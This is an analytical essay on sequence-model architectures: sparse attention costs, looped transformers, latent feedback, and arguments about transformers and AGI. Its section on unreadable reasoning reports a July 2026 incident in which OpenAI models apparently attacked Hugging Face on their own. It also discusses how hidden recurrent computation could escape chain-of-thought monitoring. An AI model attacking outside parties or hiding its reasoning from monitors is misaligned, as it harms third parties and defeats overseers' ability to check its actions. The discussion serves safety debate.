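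Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache is read for each token, but not how much is stored. If each query reads 2,048 entries, the example transformer reads 268 MB per token at any length, while full attention would read 131 GB at a million tokens. The model also has to select those entries. If it does so by scanning an index of 128 bytes per token and layer, the scan adds about 4.1 GB at a million tokens. The total is then about 30 times less than for full attention but 65 times more than for reading and writing the recurrent state, and it keeps growing with the length of the text. A server could keep part of the cache in cheaper memory.

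### What it costs to switch

A **kernel** is a program written for one operation on one kind of chip. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) notes that Mamba is much slower without custom kernels. Even with them, a memory leak limited Mamba to 300 simultaneous samples, although in theory it had room for 20,000. Code for one chip may also be of little use on another. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026), for example, redesigns a delta-rule layer for TPUs.

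**Training on many chips.** When several chips share one long text, attention layers exchange keys and values that grow with the text, while linear recurrent layers can pass on a fixed-size summary. Tencent Tech describes how K3 uses this. Nonlinear recurrent layers lack this advantage because each chip has to wait for the previous chip's final state. *StateFlow* (2026) presents general software that speeds up the training of linear recurrent models with up to 32 billion parameters, although the gains are smaller for larger models.

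**Prefix caching.** When two requests share an opening passage, a transformer can reuse its cache up to the token where they diverge. A recurrent model can resume only from a point where the server saved its state. K3's state takes up about 434 MB at 32 bits per number, as much as the KV cache for 15,700 tokens, so saving it every 15,700 tokens would double the memory needed for a stored text. A recurrent model also has to restore an earlier state when it rejects tokens drafted by a smaller model, whereas a transformer only has to delete their cache entries.

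**Numerical stability.** Rounding errors can build up in the state, so a lab may have to store it at higher precision, as with Olmo Hybrid.

A lab pays most of these costs only once, and they are falling because AI can now write much of the code. Moonshot's Kimi blog reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimization. This weakens the software part of Hooker's argument, since an unusual design no longer needs as many specialist programmers. But AI can speed up transformer kernels just as well.

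### What would give attention-free models a lasting advantage

Developers of hybrid models have already built much of the software that attention-free models need, including recurrent kernels and ways to save states. Removing attention entirely would only eliminate the last growing cache. If that cache accounts for 20% of a hybrid's running cost, eliminating it reduces the cost by at most a factor of 1.25. At the sixfold yearly progress estimated earlier, the same gain takes about six weeks, and a lab would give it up for slightly better recall.

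The saving would be larger if agents routinely worked with much longer texts. At 10 million tokens, the compressed hybrid in the table needs 92 GB per user, more than an 80 GB chip can hold, while the recurrent state still takes 33.5 MB. This advantage would last only if sparse attention and cheaper memory failed to keep the cost of the cache down. The attention-free model would also have to pass the recall tests to show that it saves money without making the agent worse.

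Hardware could help by keeping the state next to the arithmetic units. One head's state in the example is only 32 KB, but the states for 32 users across all heads and layers take more than 1 GB, far more than a current GPU's fast on-chip memory can hold. A chip with several gigabytes of such memory could update the states without accessing main memory for each token. It would also help nonlinear networks, whose main problem is that they must run many small steps in sequence. But chipmakers would need to expect years of demand, and as long as the leading recurrent models are hybrids that also use attention, chipmakers have good reason to keep their chips fast at attention too.

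The most useful software advance would be a version of Newton's method that handles full matrices in a few iterations and trains about as fast as Gated DeltaNet. Even that might not give attention-free models a lasting advantage, because a hybrid could use the same layer and keep its attention.

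## How to count models that repeat their layers

The recurrent models described so far carry a state from one token to the next. A looped transformer instead applies the same layers repeatedly to each token, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be one. A forecaster needs to know how much looping helps transformers and whether it makes them more like recurrent networks.

### Twenty-two layers used twice

In *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), researchers at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin describe a small open-weight model of the same name, which has 22 transformer layers. Raschka explains that each token's vector passes through all 22 layers from first to last, then through all of them again, before the model predicts the next token.

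| | 22 layers, used once | 22 layers, used twice | 44 distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer applications per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Parameters in the layers | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Computation in the layers (relative) | 1 | about 2 | about 2 |
| KV cache (relative) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Looping therefore reduces the memory needed for weights, but not the computation or the KV cache. A token's vector has changed by the time it returns to layer 1, so the layer computes new keys and values and must store both sets. Boss Zhipin's researchers tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved its size but lost part of the improvement, so they kept the caches separate. The extra memory is an obstacle on small machines. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, had to process prompts in chunks, among other repairs, to make the model usable as an agent. Chunking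 allowed texts 2.7 times as long in 32 GiB of memory.

The base model scored 63.8 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 47.6 for the company's previous model of the same size and 51.8 for Qwen3.5-4B. These scores don't show how much looping helped, because the new model also had more and better training data. In the company's tests of the loop itself, using more than two passes added little, slowed training and made it less stable. Training with the loop from the start worked much better than adding it to a finished transformer.

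### Choosing the number of passes

The idea goes back to *Universal Transformers* (2018), which describes a model that applies a shared layer repeatedly and can apply it more times to some tokens than to others. After each step, a small learned function gives each token a halting probability. The model adds these up and stops processing a token once the sum passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.99 and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it stops after three steps. This halting method came from a 2016 paper on recurrent networks. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), later researchers found it unstable and often left it out.

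ByteDance and several universities built Ouro, a pair of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that use up to four passes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a gate that estimates, after each pass, the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. Suppose it gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three passes:

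```

cumulative
stop after pass 1   0.2              = 0.20     0.20
stop after pass 2   0.8 x 0.5        = 0.40     0.60
stop after pass 3   0.8 x 0.5 x 0.6  = 0.24     0.84
stop after pass 4   the rest         = 0.16     1.00
```

With a threshold of 0.5, the model uses the prediction from pass 2, and with 0.8 it uses the one from pass 3. Plain training tends to push all the probability onto the last pass, because passes with more weight get more training and improve faster. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a reward for spreading the probability out. Raschka notes that the released software still computes all four passes, so stopping early doesn't yet save any computation.

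The smaller Ouro model scored 41.2 on MMLU after one pass, 60.4 after two, 66.7 after three and 67.5 after four. Its score fell slowly beyond the four passes it was trained for, to 64.5 after eight. Zhu and colleagues had started training with eight passes but cut the number to four when the loss became unstable. They also tried reinforcement learning, without a significant gain. They suspect that small models had little room left to improve, and that fast generation software, which is designed for every token to take the same path, contributed to the problem.

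The larger Ouro model scored 55.7 on MMLU-Pro, slightly above the 53.7 of Qwen3's base model with 8 billion parameters. But four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10 billion, so Ouro saves weights and not running costs. (Qwen3 trained on almost five times as many tokens, but the data differed too much for a clean comparison of training costs.)

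In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), a small router selects which tokens go through the shared layers again. *Looped Transformers*, a 2026 survey by Le, Doan and colleagues, compares versions trained on 20 billion tokens. An ordinary transformer had a loss of 2.782. Giving every token two passes raised the loss to 2.808 at the same compute. With the router, the loss was 2.775 and the model needed 25% less compute. But the advantage depends on size. Raschka notes that the ordinary transformer was best at the smallest scale tested, and that several of the curves nearly meet at the largest training budget.

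*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a much deeper model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two ordinary layers, four shared layers that it repeats, and two more ordinary layers. With 32 repeats, these eight layers give 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications. The number of repeats varied at random during training so that users could choose it later.

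Two attempts to train Huginn failed. In one, the vectors for all tokens became nearly identical, and in the other, the model learned to ignore the loop. The final model solved none of GSM8K's school math problems with one repeat and 35 to 42% with 32 repeats, depending on the scoring rule. After 180 billion training tokens, it solved 9 to 10% and a matching model without the loop solved about 2%, but the matching model also used far less computation. More repeats eventually stop helping. Le and colleagues report scores of 58.5, 64.7 and 65.2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for 8, 16 and 32 repeats. In a separate speed test, Huginn's output fell from 726 to 380 to 201 tokens per second.

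### More reasoning but no more stored facts

Looping helps a model use the information it has stored, but doesn't let it store more. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size* (2025). To measure storage, they trained models to memorize 640,000 random numbers, each with 50,257 possible values, or about 10 million bits in total. Using the layers two or three times left the amount stored almost unchanged. To measure reasoning, they gave models artificial word problems. A four-layer model solved 46% of the 15-step problems when it ran through its layers once, and 62% when it ran through them twice. The test had 500 problems, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

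Their measure of storage is flawed because it depends on how confident the model is rather than whether it is right. But the Ouro team found the same thing with a measure that does depend on the right answers. Its small test models held about 2 bits per parameter after memorizing invented biographies, with or without looping.

The Ouro team also gave small models nested sums to solve without writing any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a transformer with 12 distinct layers got 35% right, while one with three layers used four times got 92%. Both apply 12 layers to each token, so extra computation can't explain the gap. A model with six layers used twice also got only 35%, so accuracy depends heavily on how many distinct layers the model has and how often it repeats them.

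Huginn shows a similar pattern on science questions. Its score rose from 38 to 49 when the prompt included a relevant fact. OLMo 2, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, went from 46 to 53, so supplying the fact halved the gap between them.

Extra passes also help with state tracking, at least in theory. In the cup problem, doubling the depth squares the number of swaps a model could follow. But the theoretical limit on transformers still applies to any model with a fixed number of passes.

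### What looping saves at equal cost

When a looped model beats an ordinary one with the same number of weights, it may do so only because it computes more. Looped models compare less favorably with ordinary models of equal depth. In one such comparison, which Le and colleagues describe from *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a model that used 12 layers twice scored 34.3 on math word problems, while one with 24 distinct layers scored 29.3. But the looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. A model that used four layers six times scored 4.5 points lower on the math problems than the one with 24 distinct layers.

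*SMELT* (2026) cites an estimate that r passes through a shared block are worth r^0.46 distinct blocks. Four passes are then worth only 1.9 blocks but take as much compute as four. However, the looped models behind this estimate had fewer weights than the transformers they were compared with, which could explain why they performed worse.

The SMELT team, mainly from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, removed that handicap by using mixture-of-experts models. One of their ordinary models has 12 layers, and its looped counterpart uses the middle six twice, for 18 layer applications. To offset the computation added by the six extra applications, the team narrowed the vectors from 1,280 to 1,056 entries. This also reduced the number of weights, so they raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. The looped model's computation per token, total weights and KV cache are all within 4%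 of the ordinary model's.

Two passes worked better than three or four, because each extra pass requires a narrower model. The looped models had a lower loss at every size, up to 54 billion parameters. The team estimates from the scaling curves that looping saves 6.8 to 10.0% of training compute at 10^20 operations and 14.7 to 18.0% at 10^21. At the sixfold yearly progress used earlier, a saving of 6.8 to 18% equals about 14 to 40 days of progress. Olmo Hybrid's saving in tokens equaled almost three months by the same conversion.

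The saving may grow with scale, but the evidence is weak. At 10^22 operations, the estimated saving reaches 20 to 24%, but the 95% interval includes zero for two of the three kinds of model. The largest run used about 2 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the compute estimated earlier for Kimi K2.

### What OpenAI has said about GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, used recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

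That statement neither confirms nor rules out looping. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example (OpenAI has not disclosed the number), Astra could apply 150 layers per token by using 75 layers twice or by using 150 distinct layers once. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If so, they effectively confirmed the design. But the Pachocki statement Raschka quotes doesn't mention looping, and Raschka, writing after the release, still called the report unconfirmed, though very likely true.

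Pachocki promised more details about the architecture. Until OpenAI provides them, looping in GPT-6 Astra is likely but not established. The report is only weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, since OpenAI could have changed the design.

Even if the report is right, looping probably explains little of Astra's success. Raschka gives more credit to its training data and methods, and SMELT's modest savings support this. Kahn writes that studies have found savings of 50 to 90% in computing power, which is hard to reconcile with SMELT. Savings of that size are more plausible for parameters, since Ouro matched some models that have two to three times as many. Either way, looping has little effect on a forecast about architecture, because a looped model that relies on attention still counts as a transformer under the market rules discussed earlier.

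### Passing a hidden state to the next token

A looped transformer differs from a classic recurrent network because it still looks up earlier tokens in a KV cache instead of carrying a fixed-size state. But a newer design does pass a hidden state from token to token.

| | LSTM | Looped transformer | Full-bandwidth Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it repeats | the same update for each token | layers within each token | the same layers for each token, with feedback |
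| Hidden vector returned as input for the next token | yes | no | yes |
| Separate entries for earlier tokens | no | yes | yes |
| Parallel training across the text | no | yes | yes, in up to three passes |

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit on how information moves in ordinary transformers. Attention lets later tokens read earlier tokens' results, but only in layers above the one that produced them. A result from layer 20 can't reach layer 5 of the next token unless the model outputs it as a token, and with 50,000 possible tokens, each one carries at most 16 bits. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) makes the same point and adds that a written token commits the model to one continuation, while a hidden vector could keep several open.

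The Full-bandwidth Transformer takes the final layer's vector for one token, combines it with the embedding of the token the model has just chosen, and uses the result as its next input. A gate computed from the chosen token scales each entry of the transformed vector. This adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate a token.

Training is harder because each input now depends on the final vector of the token before it. Wang and colleagues first run the whole text in the ordinary way. They then shift all the final vectors one position to the right and run the text again with these vectors as feedback. Three passes are enough for the vectors to settle. This process resembles the repeated guessing that makes nonlinear recurrent networks trainable in parallel. To limit computation, they use the extra passes mostly in the last quarter of training. With at most two passes, the feedback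 became unstable over longer stretches, but using three passes in 3% of batches fixed this.

They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, the best result on GSM8K with the training schedule that used less compute was 71.8%. An ordinary transformer scored 68.4% with the same number of tokens and 70.1% with a trillion. They say that feedback helps about as much as training on 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra passes use 28 to 50% more compute, depending on the schedule, so the net saving in compute is about 15% at best. The saving in tokens would matter more to a lab that is short of text.

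A follow-up paper, *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), describes a schedule that uses less compute by randomly picking one or two passes for each update. In another, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), layers can also read the outputs of individual layers from the previous token.

Wang and colleagues stress that their model keeps every earlier entry in its KV cache, whereas a recurrent network overwrites earlier information. Under the three-way wording, their model would probably still count as a hybrid, because it has full attention and also passes a vector along the whole text.

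### The dispute over reasoning that people can't read

Developers read a model's chain of thought to check what it is doing and why. Kahn gives an example from July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own and investigators worked out what had happened partly by reading the models' reasoning. Critics fear that looping will move this reasoning into vectors that nobody can read. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

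Raschka replies that looping doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning, and that any larger model also does more computation per word. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna writes 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, yet few people worry that Sol's reasoning is harder to read. Astra's system card reports that Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than Sol's, mostly because Astra writes less. Pachocki agrees that monitoring is getting harder, but attributes this to causes other than architecture.

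Raschka's reply is convincing for two passes, since 22 layers used twice perform no more hidden steps than 44 distinct layers. It is weaker for many passes, because an operator can add passes after training without adding weights. For example, Huginn with 64 repeats would apply 260 layers to each token. Labs so far have little reason to use that many passes, since Nanbeige and SMELT did best with two and Ouro's scores mostly fell beyond about four.

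Feedback between tokens is more worrying because the hidden steps can continue from one token to the next. Over 1,000 tokens, a model with 44 layers could apply 44,000 layers in sequence without having to write out the intermediate results. An ordinary transformer can have an equally long chain, but only by passing through the text. Wang and colleagues' base model wrote shorter reasoning with feedback. The effect weakened after instruction tuning, possibly because the tuning examples came from models that wrote everything out.

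Safety concerns could slow some recurrent designs, and already have if OpenAI did restrict looping in Astra to keep its reasoning readable. Kokotajlo called for an industry standard on readable reasoning, and which designs it affected would depend on the details. A limit on hidden steps between written words would mainly restrict deep loops, feedback between tokens and nonlinear recurrent networks. It would hardly affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose recurrent layers are linear and whose information still has to pass through the same 93 layers. A ban on any hidden state passed between tokens would rule out K3.1 Pro too, but would be hard to justify while the equally unreadable KV cache was still allowed.

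SMELT estimates that a lab that gave up looping would fall two to six weeks behind. That loss is small enough that a voluntary agreement might hold. An agreement would be much harder to sustain if feedback between tokens turned out to be worth a year or more of progress.

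## How to weigh the argument that transformers lack something AGI needs

The savings measured so far would put a rival design only months ahead of transformers. A rival would have a much better chance of reaching AGI first if transformers stopped improving short of it, and several well-known researchers expect they will. They say today's models are poor at learning from few examples, learning after training, remembering over long periods and understanding the physical world.

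One of these gaps can decide which architecture reaches AGI first only if it comes from the architecture, rather than the data or training method, and the solution can't be added to transformers. If a new kind of memory works best alongside full attention, for example, the winner is a hybrid under the three-way wording, and attention-free models gain no advantage.

### Learning from few examples

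François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how well a system turns limited experience into new skills. By this standard, a program that plays chess well after a billion games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after 50. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, similarly said in a November 2025 interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

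The difference in training data is enormous. A 13-year-old has heard or read roughly 100 million words, while Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings of efficiency. Olmo Hybrid's saving in tokens was less than one doubling, so adding recurrent layers is clearly not the missing ingredient. (Children also see and touch things, and evolution has shaped their brains, so word counts exaggerate the difference.)

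ARC-AGI-3 tests the other half of Chollet's definition, learning something new on the spot. The player gets a turn-based game without instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 had also passed 97%.

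The models did not get there by brute force. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. But its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

This is strong evidence against the claim that leading models can't learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience. It doesn't fully answer Chollet, because his measure accounts for prior experience and Astra had far more of it than any human player. The games also have fixed rules and clear endings, and ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI.

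The test is also weak evidence about architecture. The models near 100% all come from labs that don't publish their designs, and Latent Space calls Astra "lightly looped". The open-weight models with a listed score are all below 6%, and Kimi K3 has no listed score.

Sutskever has not publicly blamed attention for poor generalization. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him as saying in 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will end" because there is only one internet. A shortage of text affects every architecture, though it hurts less efficient ones more.

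To show that architecture is the cause, researchers would have to pretrain a transformer and a rival on the same data, then count how many examples each needs to learn a new skill. The rival would have to learn the skill from several times fewer examples, at more than one model size, even when both models are trained the same way.

### Learning after training

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so even if a user corrects it a hundred times, the next conversation starts from the same weights. Training on each correction would update the weights, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many skills, so a change that helps with one task can damage others.

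Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AGI might work, considers it a fundamental limit that a model with fixed weights can only accumulate text in its context, while people build whole fields of knowledge by learning from their own discoveries over decades. He expects AGI to come from an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" instead of today's language models. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models until January 2026, objects more narrowly that when a model fails at something hard, it has no good way to revise its beliefs and get unstuck.

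Both objections are mainly about how models learn. The weights of Mamba and RWKV are as fixed after training as a transformer's, and a lab can update a transformer's weights at any time.

It may not even need to touch the attention layers. Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, proposes a small second network that turns the facts and corrections in a session into a change to the main model's feed-forward weights. The change is low-rank, meaning that it is the product of two thin matrices. With vectors as long as Kimi K3's and a rank of 16, for example, one square matrix would need:

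```
W_new = W + U V^T

W          7,168 x 7,168     = 51.4 million numbers
U and V    2 x 7,168 x 16    =  0.23 million numbers, or 0.4% of W
```

The second network revises its estimate of the right change as the session goes on. Hernández-Lobato also specifies how to compare the idea with putting the same information in the prompt or retrieving it from storage. That is the right comparison because both alternatives already work and don't risk damaging the weights.

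*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights without any training and gained 6.6 points on problems it had not seen. But continual learning would require such gains to add up over hundreds of edits without harming other skills.

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, still describes deployed models as "largely static". It proposes a separate sleep phase in which a model takes in new facts while limiting what it forgets. This suggests that learning after deployment is an unsolved problem, but not that transformers make it hard.

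A good test would be to give a transformer and a rival architecture the same stream of work over several months, with the same update method and compute. If the transformer lost old skills or stopped picking up new ones while the rival did neither, the architecture would be the cause. If both failed, the cause would more likely be the update method.

### Memory that outlasts the conversation

An agent that writes 50 tokens per second fills a context of a million tokens in about five and a half hours, and then its software has to drop or summarize something. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) relays an argument from Google DeepMind researchers that a long context isn't a stable memory, and that using one is more like leafing through old notes.

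Several designs try to give a model a memory that learns while it runs. They are less exotic than they sound, because the delta rule already does this. Suppose that a layer's state S should return the value v for the key k. One can measure its error and take a single step of ordinary gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, with step size b:

```
error      = 1/2 |S^T k - v|^2
gradient   = k (S^T k - v)^T

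S_new      = S - b k (S^T k - v)^T
           = (I - b k k^T) S + b k v^T
```

The last line is the general update given earlier, with all forgetting gates set to 1. So each recurrent layer in Kimi K3.1 Pro already takes a small learning step at every token. The layer learns a single matrix, which resets for the next conversation.

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2024), from Google, replaces the matrix with a small neural network of one or more layers. The network's weights change at every token, and they change more when the token is surprising, meaning that the network predicted its value badly. Momentum spreads the effect of a surprise over the tokens that follow, and a forgetting gate removes old information.

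A year later the same group published *Nested Learning*, which treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In its example model, Hope, some blocks update often and others only after long stretches of text. The slow blocks are supposed to keep information that the fast ones would overwrite.

The startup Pathway's Dragon Hatchling model has a state that represents the strength of connections between artificial neurons. A connection grows stronger when the two neurons it links are active together. In the GPU version, this amounts to a form of linear attention with a very large state. Under the three-way wording, the model is attention-free.

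| Design | Largest model | Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million parameters | better than transformers of similar size; found needles in texts of over 2 million tokens | its developers at Google |
| Hope | 1.3 billion | about 57 on average on common language tests, against 52 for a transformer | its developers at Google |
| Dragon Hatchling | 1 billion | about level with a transformer of GPT-2's design | Pathway |

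The developers reported these results themselves, on models at most about 1/2,000 the size of Kimi K3. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an outside reimplementation, found that the memory module improved on attention alone, but that Titans did not always beat established baselines. GPT-2's design dates from 2019, so matching it is a modest result. Pathway presents its model as a step towards machines that learn from experience, but the published comparison tests ordinary language modeling and translation, not learning from experience.

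These experiments show that a model can make better use of one long text. That is useful, but none of them tests memory over weeks or months, such as whether an assistant remembers in June what it learned in March.

### How far notes and retraining can go

Developers work around the missing memory. The model can write notes, its software can search old files, and the lab can release a retrained version every few months.

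ARC-AGI-3 includes a good experiment on notes. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a game. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations with OpenAI's method.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
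|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's notes were good, using a compact shorthand it made up for the position of objects, the effect of each control and the next moves in its plan. But they still lost a great deal, and even the maximum reasoning effort did not make up for it. With its reasoning kept, Astra did almost as well without extra effort. It also used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved both ways.

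So a model's own notes are a poor substitute for a fuller record, at least in these games. But the better result did not require learning in the weights. ARC Prize can't see what the preserved reasoning contains, but if it is ordinary text that OpenAI hides from customers, a transformer needed only a longer record of its own reasoning to get that result.

(The two harnesses also complicate the headline figure. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't say which one GPT-5.6 used for its 7.78%. If it was the standard one, the fair comparison is with 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise in eight weeks.)

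Retraining works better for general knowledge than for what a model learns on the job. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later, so the public model is never very out of date. But a new release won't reflect how a particular company likes its contracts drafted. The company could fine-tune its own copy every night on the day's corrections. If that worked without damaging other skills, the transformer would have continual learning for most practical purposes.

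The hardest case is experience that nobody writes down. An editor who has worked through a thousand drafts knows things about bad paragraphs that don't fit into a list of rules. A test could give a transformer and a model with a different architecture the same thousand drafts, one at a time, with the same search tools and budget. If the other model edited better afterwards, even when the transformer's weights were updated nightly, lasting memory would be an architectural problem.

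### Modeling the physical world

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued for years that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposes that a machine needs a world model to learn as efficiently as humans and animals. This model would predict how a situation will change and what each possible action would do, so that the machine can plan.

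He often supports this by comparing how much data a child and a language model take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes per second, the child has received 1.2 x 10^14 bytes. Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens, at about 4 bytes each, come to 6 x 10^13 bytes, about half as much. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and a byte of text usually carries more information than a byte of video, so the comparison is only suggestive.

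LeCun also objects to how most models learn. He argues that predicting a video pixel by pixel wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), hides part of a scene and predicts an abstract description of the hidden part.

JEPA leaves the choice of layers largely open. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video, and its developers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. According to Meta, robot arms in new labs could use this version to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. The video encoder and the predictor are both transformers, so even if LeCun is right and builds AGI this way, forecasters who favored transformers could still be right.

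The car-building task in Metaculus' criteria would be a good test of this argument. If language models kept failing at it while JEPA models built from transformers succeeded, LeCun's training method would explain the difference. Architecture would explain a transformer's failure only if the transformer and a rival architecture learned from the same video and robot data, with the same objective, and the transformer stopped improving at a level the rival passed.

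### Whether progress has stalled

Several results cited as proof of the transformer's limits support much less than some critics say. Dubach cites them and calls the transformer's worst properties "mathematical lower bounds."

One argument is that attention must take quadratic time unless the strong exponential time hypothesis, a foundational conjecture in complexity theory, is false. It is false. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The refutations don't provide a faster form of attention, but they remove the main assumption behind the proof that none exists.

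Another result, that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes state falsehoods, also holds for recurrent models. Dubach also mentions that GPT-4 got 59% on three-digit multiplication, but that is a measurement of a 2023 model, not a theorem. The state tracking limits discussed earlier are theorems about transformers, but they apply only to a single pass without a chain of thought.

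Mathematics shows the least sign of a stall. djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. These results challenge the argument, made in 2025, that language models could only recombine what they had read.

Other abilities have improved more slowly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Between the same two models, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from near zero to near the maximum. A forecaster who looked only at ARC-AGI-3 would overestimate how much changed that summer. In software engineering, Astra was still 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

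The research group Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which is messier than mathematics and harder to grade. In its October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

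In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

These failures look a lot like what Tworek describes, but they could have other causes. A lab can reward a model for every correct mathematical proof because proofs can be checked automatically, but there is no such check for a well-chosen research question. The models also lacked the months of corrections that teach an Epoch employee the house standards. And the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, which doesn't look like a ceiling if the two rounds used comparable tasks and grading. With so few tasks, though, part of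 that rise may be chance.

Epoch could learn more by giving a model several years of Epoch's drafts and editors' comments, first in the prompt and then through fine-tuning. If either method brought the model up to the standard, the problem would be a lack of experience. If both failed, that would point to the architecture only if a rival architecture succeeded with the same training.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, comes to a similar view from daily use. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, under a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer, and says its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

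### The search for a successor

People inside the leading labs also expect better architectures. Sam Altman told a group of students that he bets there is a new one to find that would be "as big of a gain" as transformers were over LSTMs. He did not say that AGI depends on finding it, so Marcus reads too much into the remark when he takes it, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, as an admission that scaling will not lead to AGI. Marcus does note that Altman did not claim to have found such an architecture.

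If Altman is right about the size of the gain, it would equal about three years of progress, by Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation for LSTMs. A lab that kept such a discovery secret could win easily. But Altman's estimate is a guess, and no matched comparison published since has shown a gain close to that size.

OpenAI is at least spending on the search for a successor to the transformer. In June 2026 it hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper and had co-led Google's Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. Huxiu cites a post by OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, naming Shazeer as the new head of architecture research. The hire is weak evidence that transformers are near their end, because Shazeer's best-known later work, on mixtures of experts and on sharing keys and values between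 attention heads, made transformers more efficient without replacing them. It does make it more likely that any successor will come from a lab that already leads with models close to transformers.

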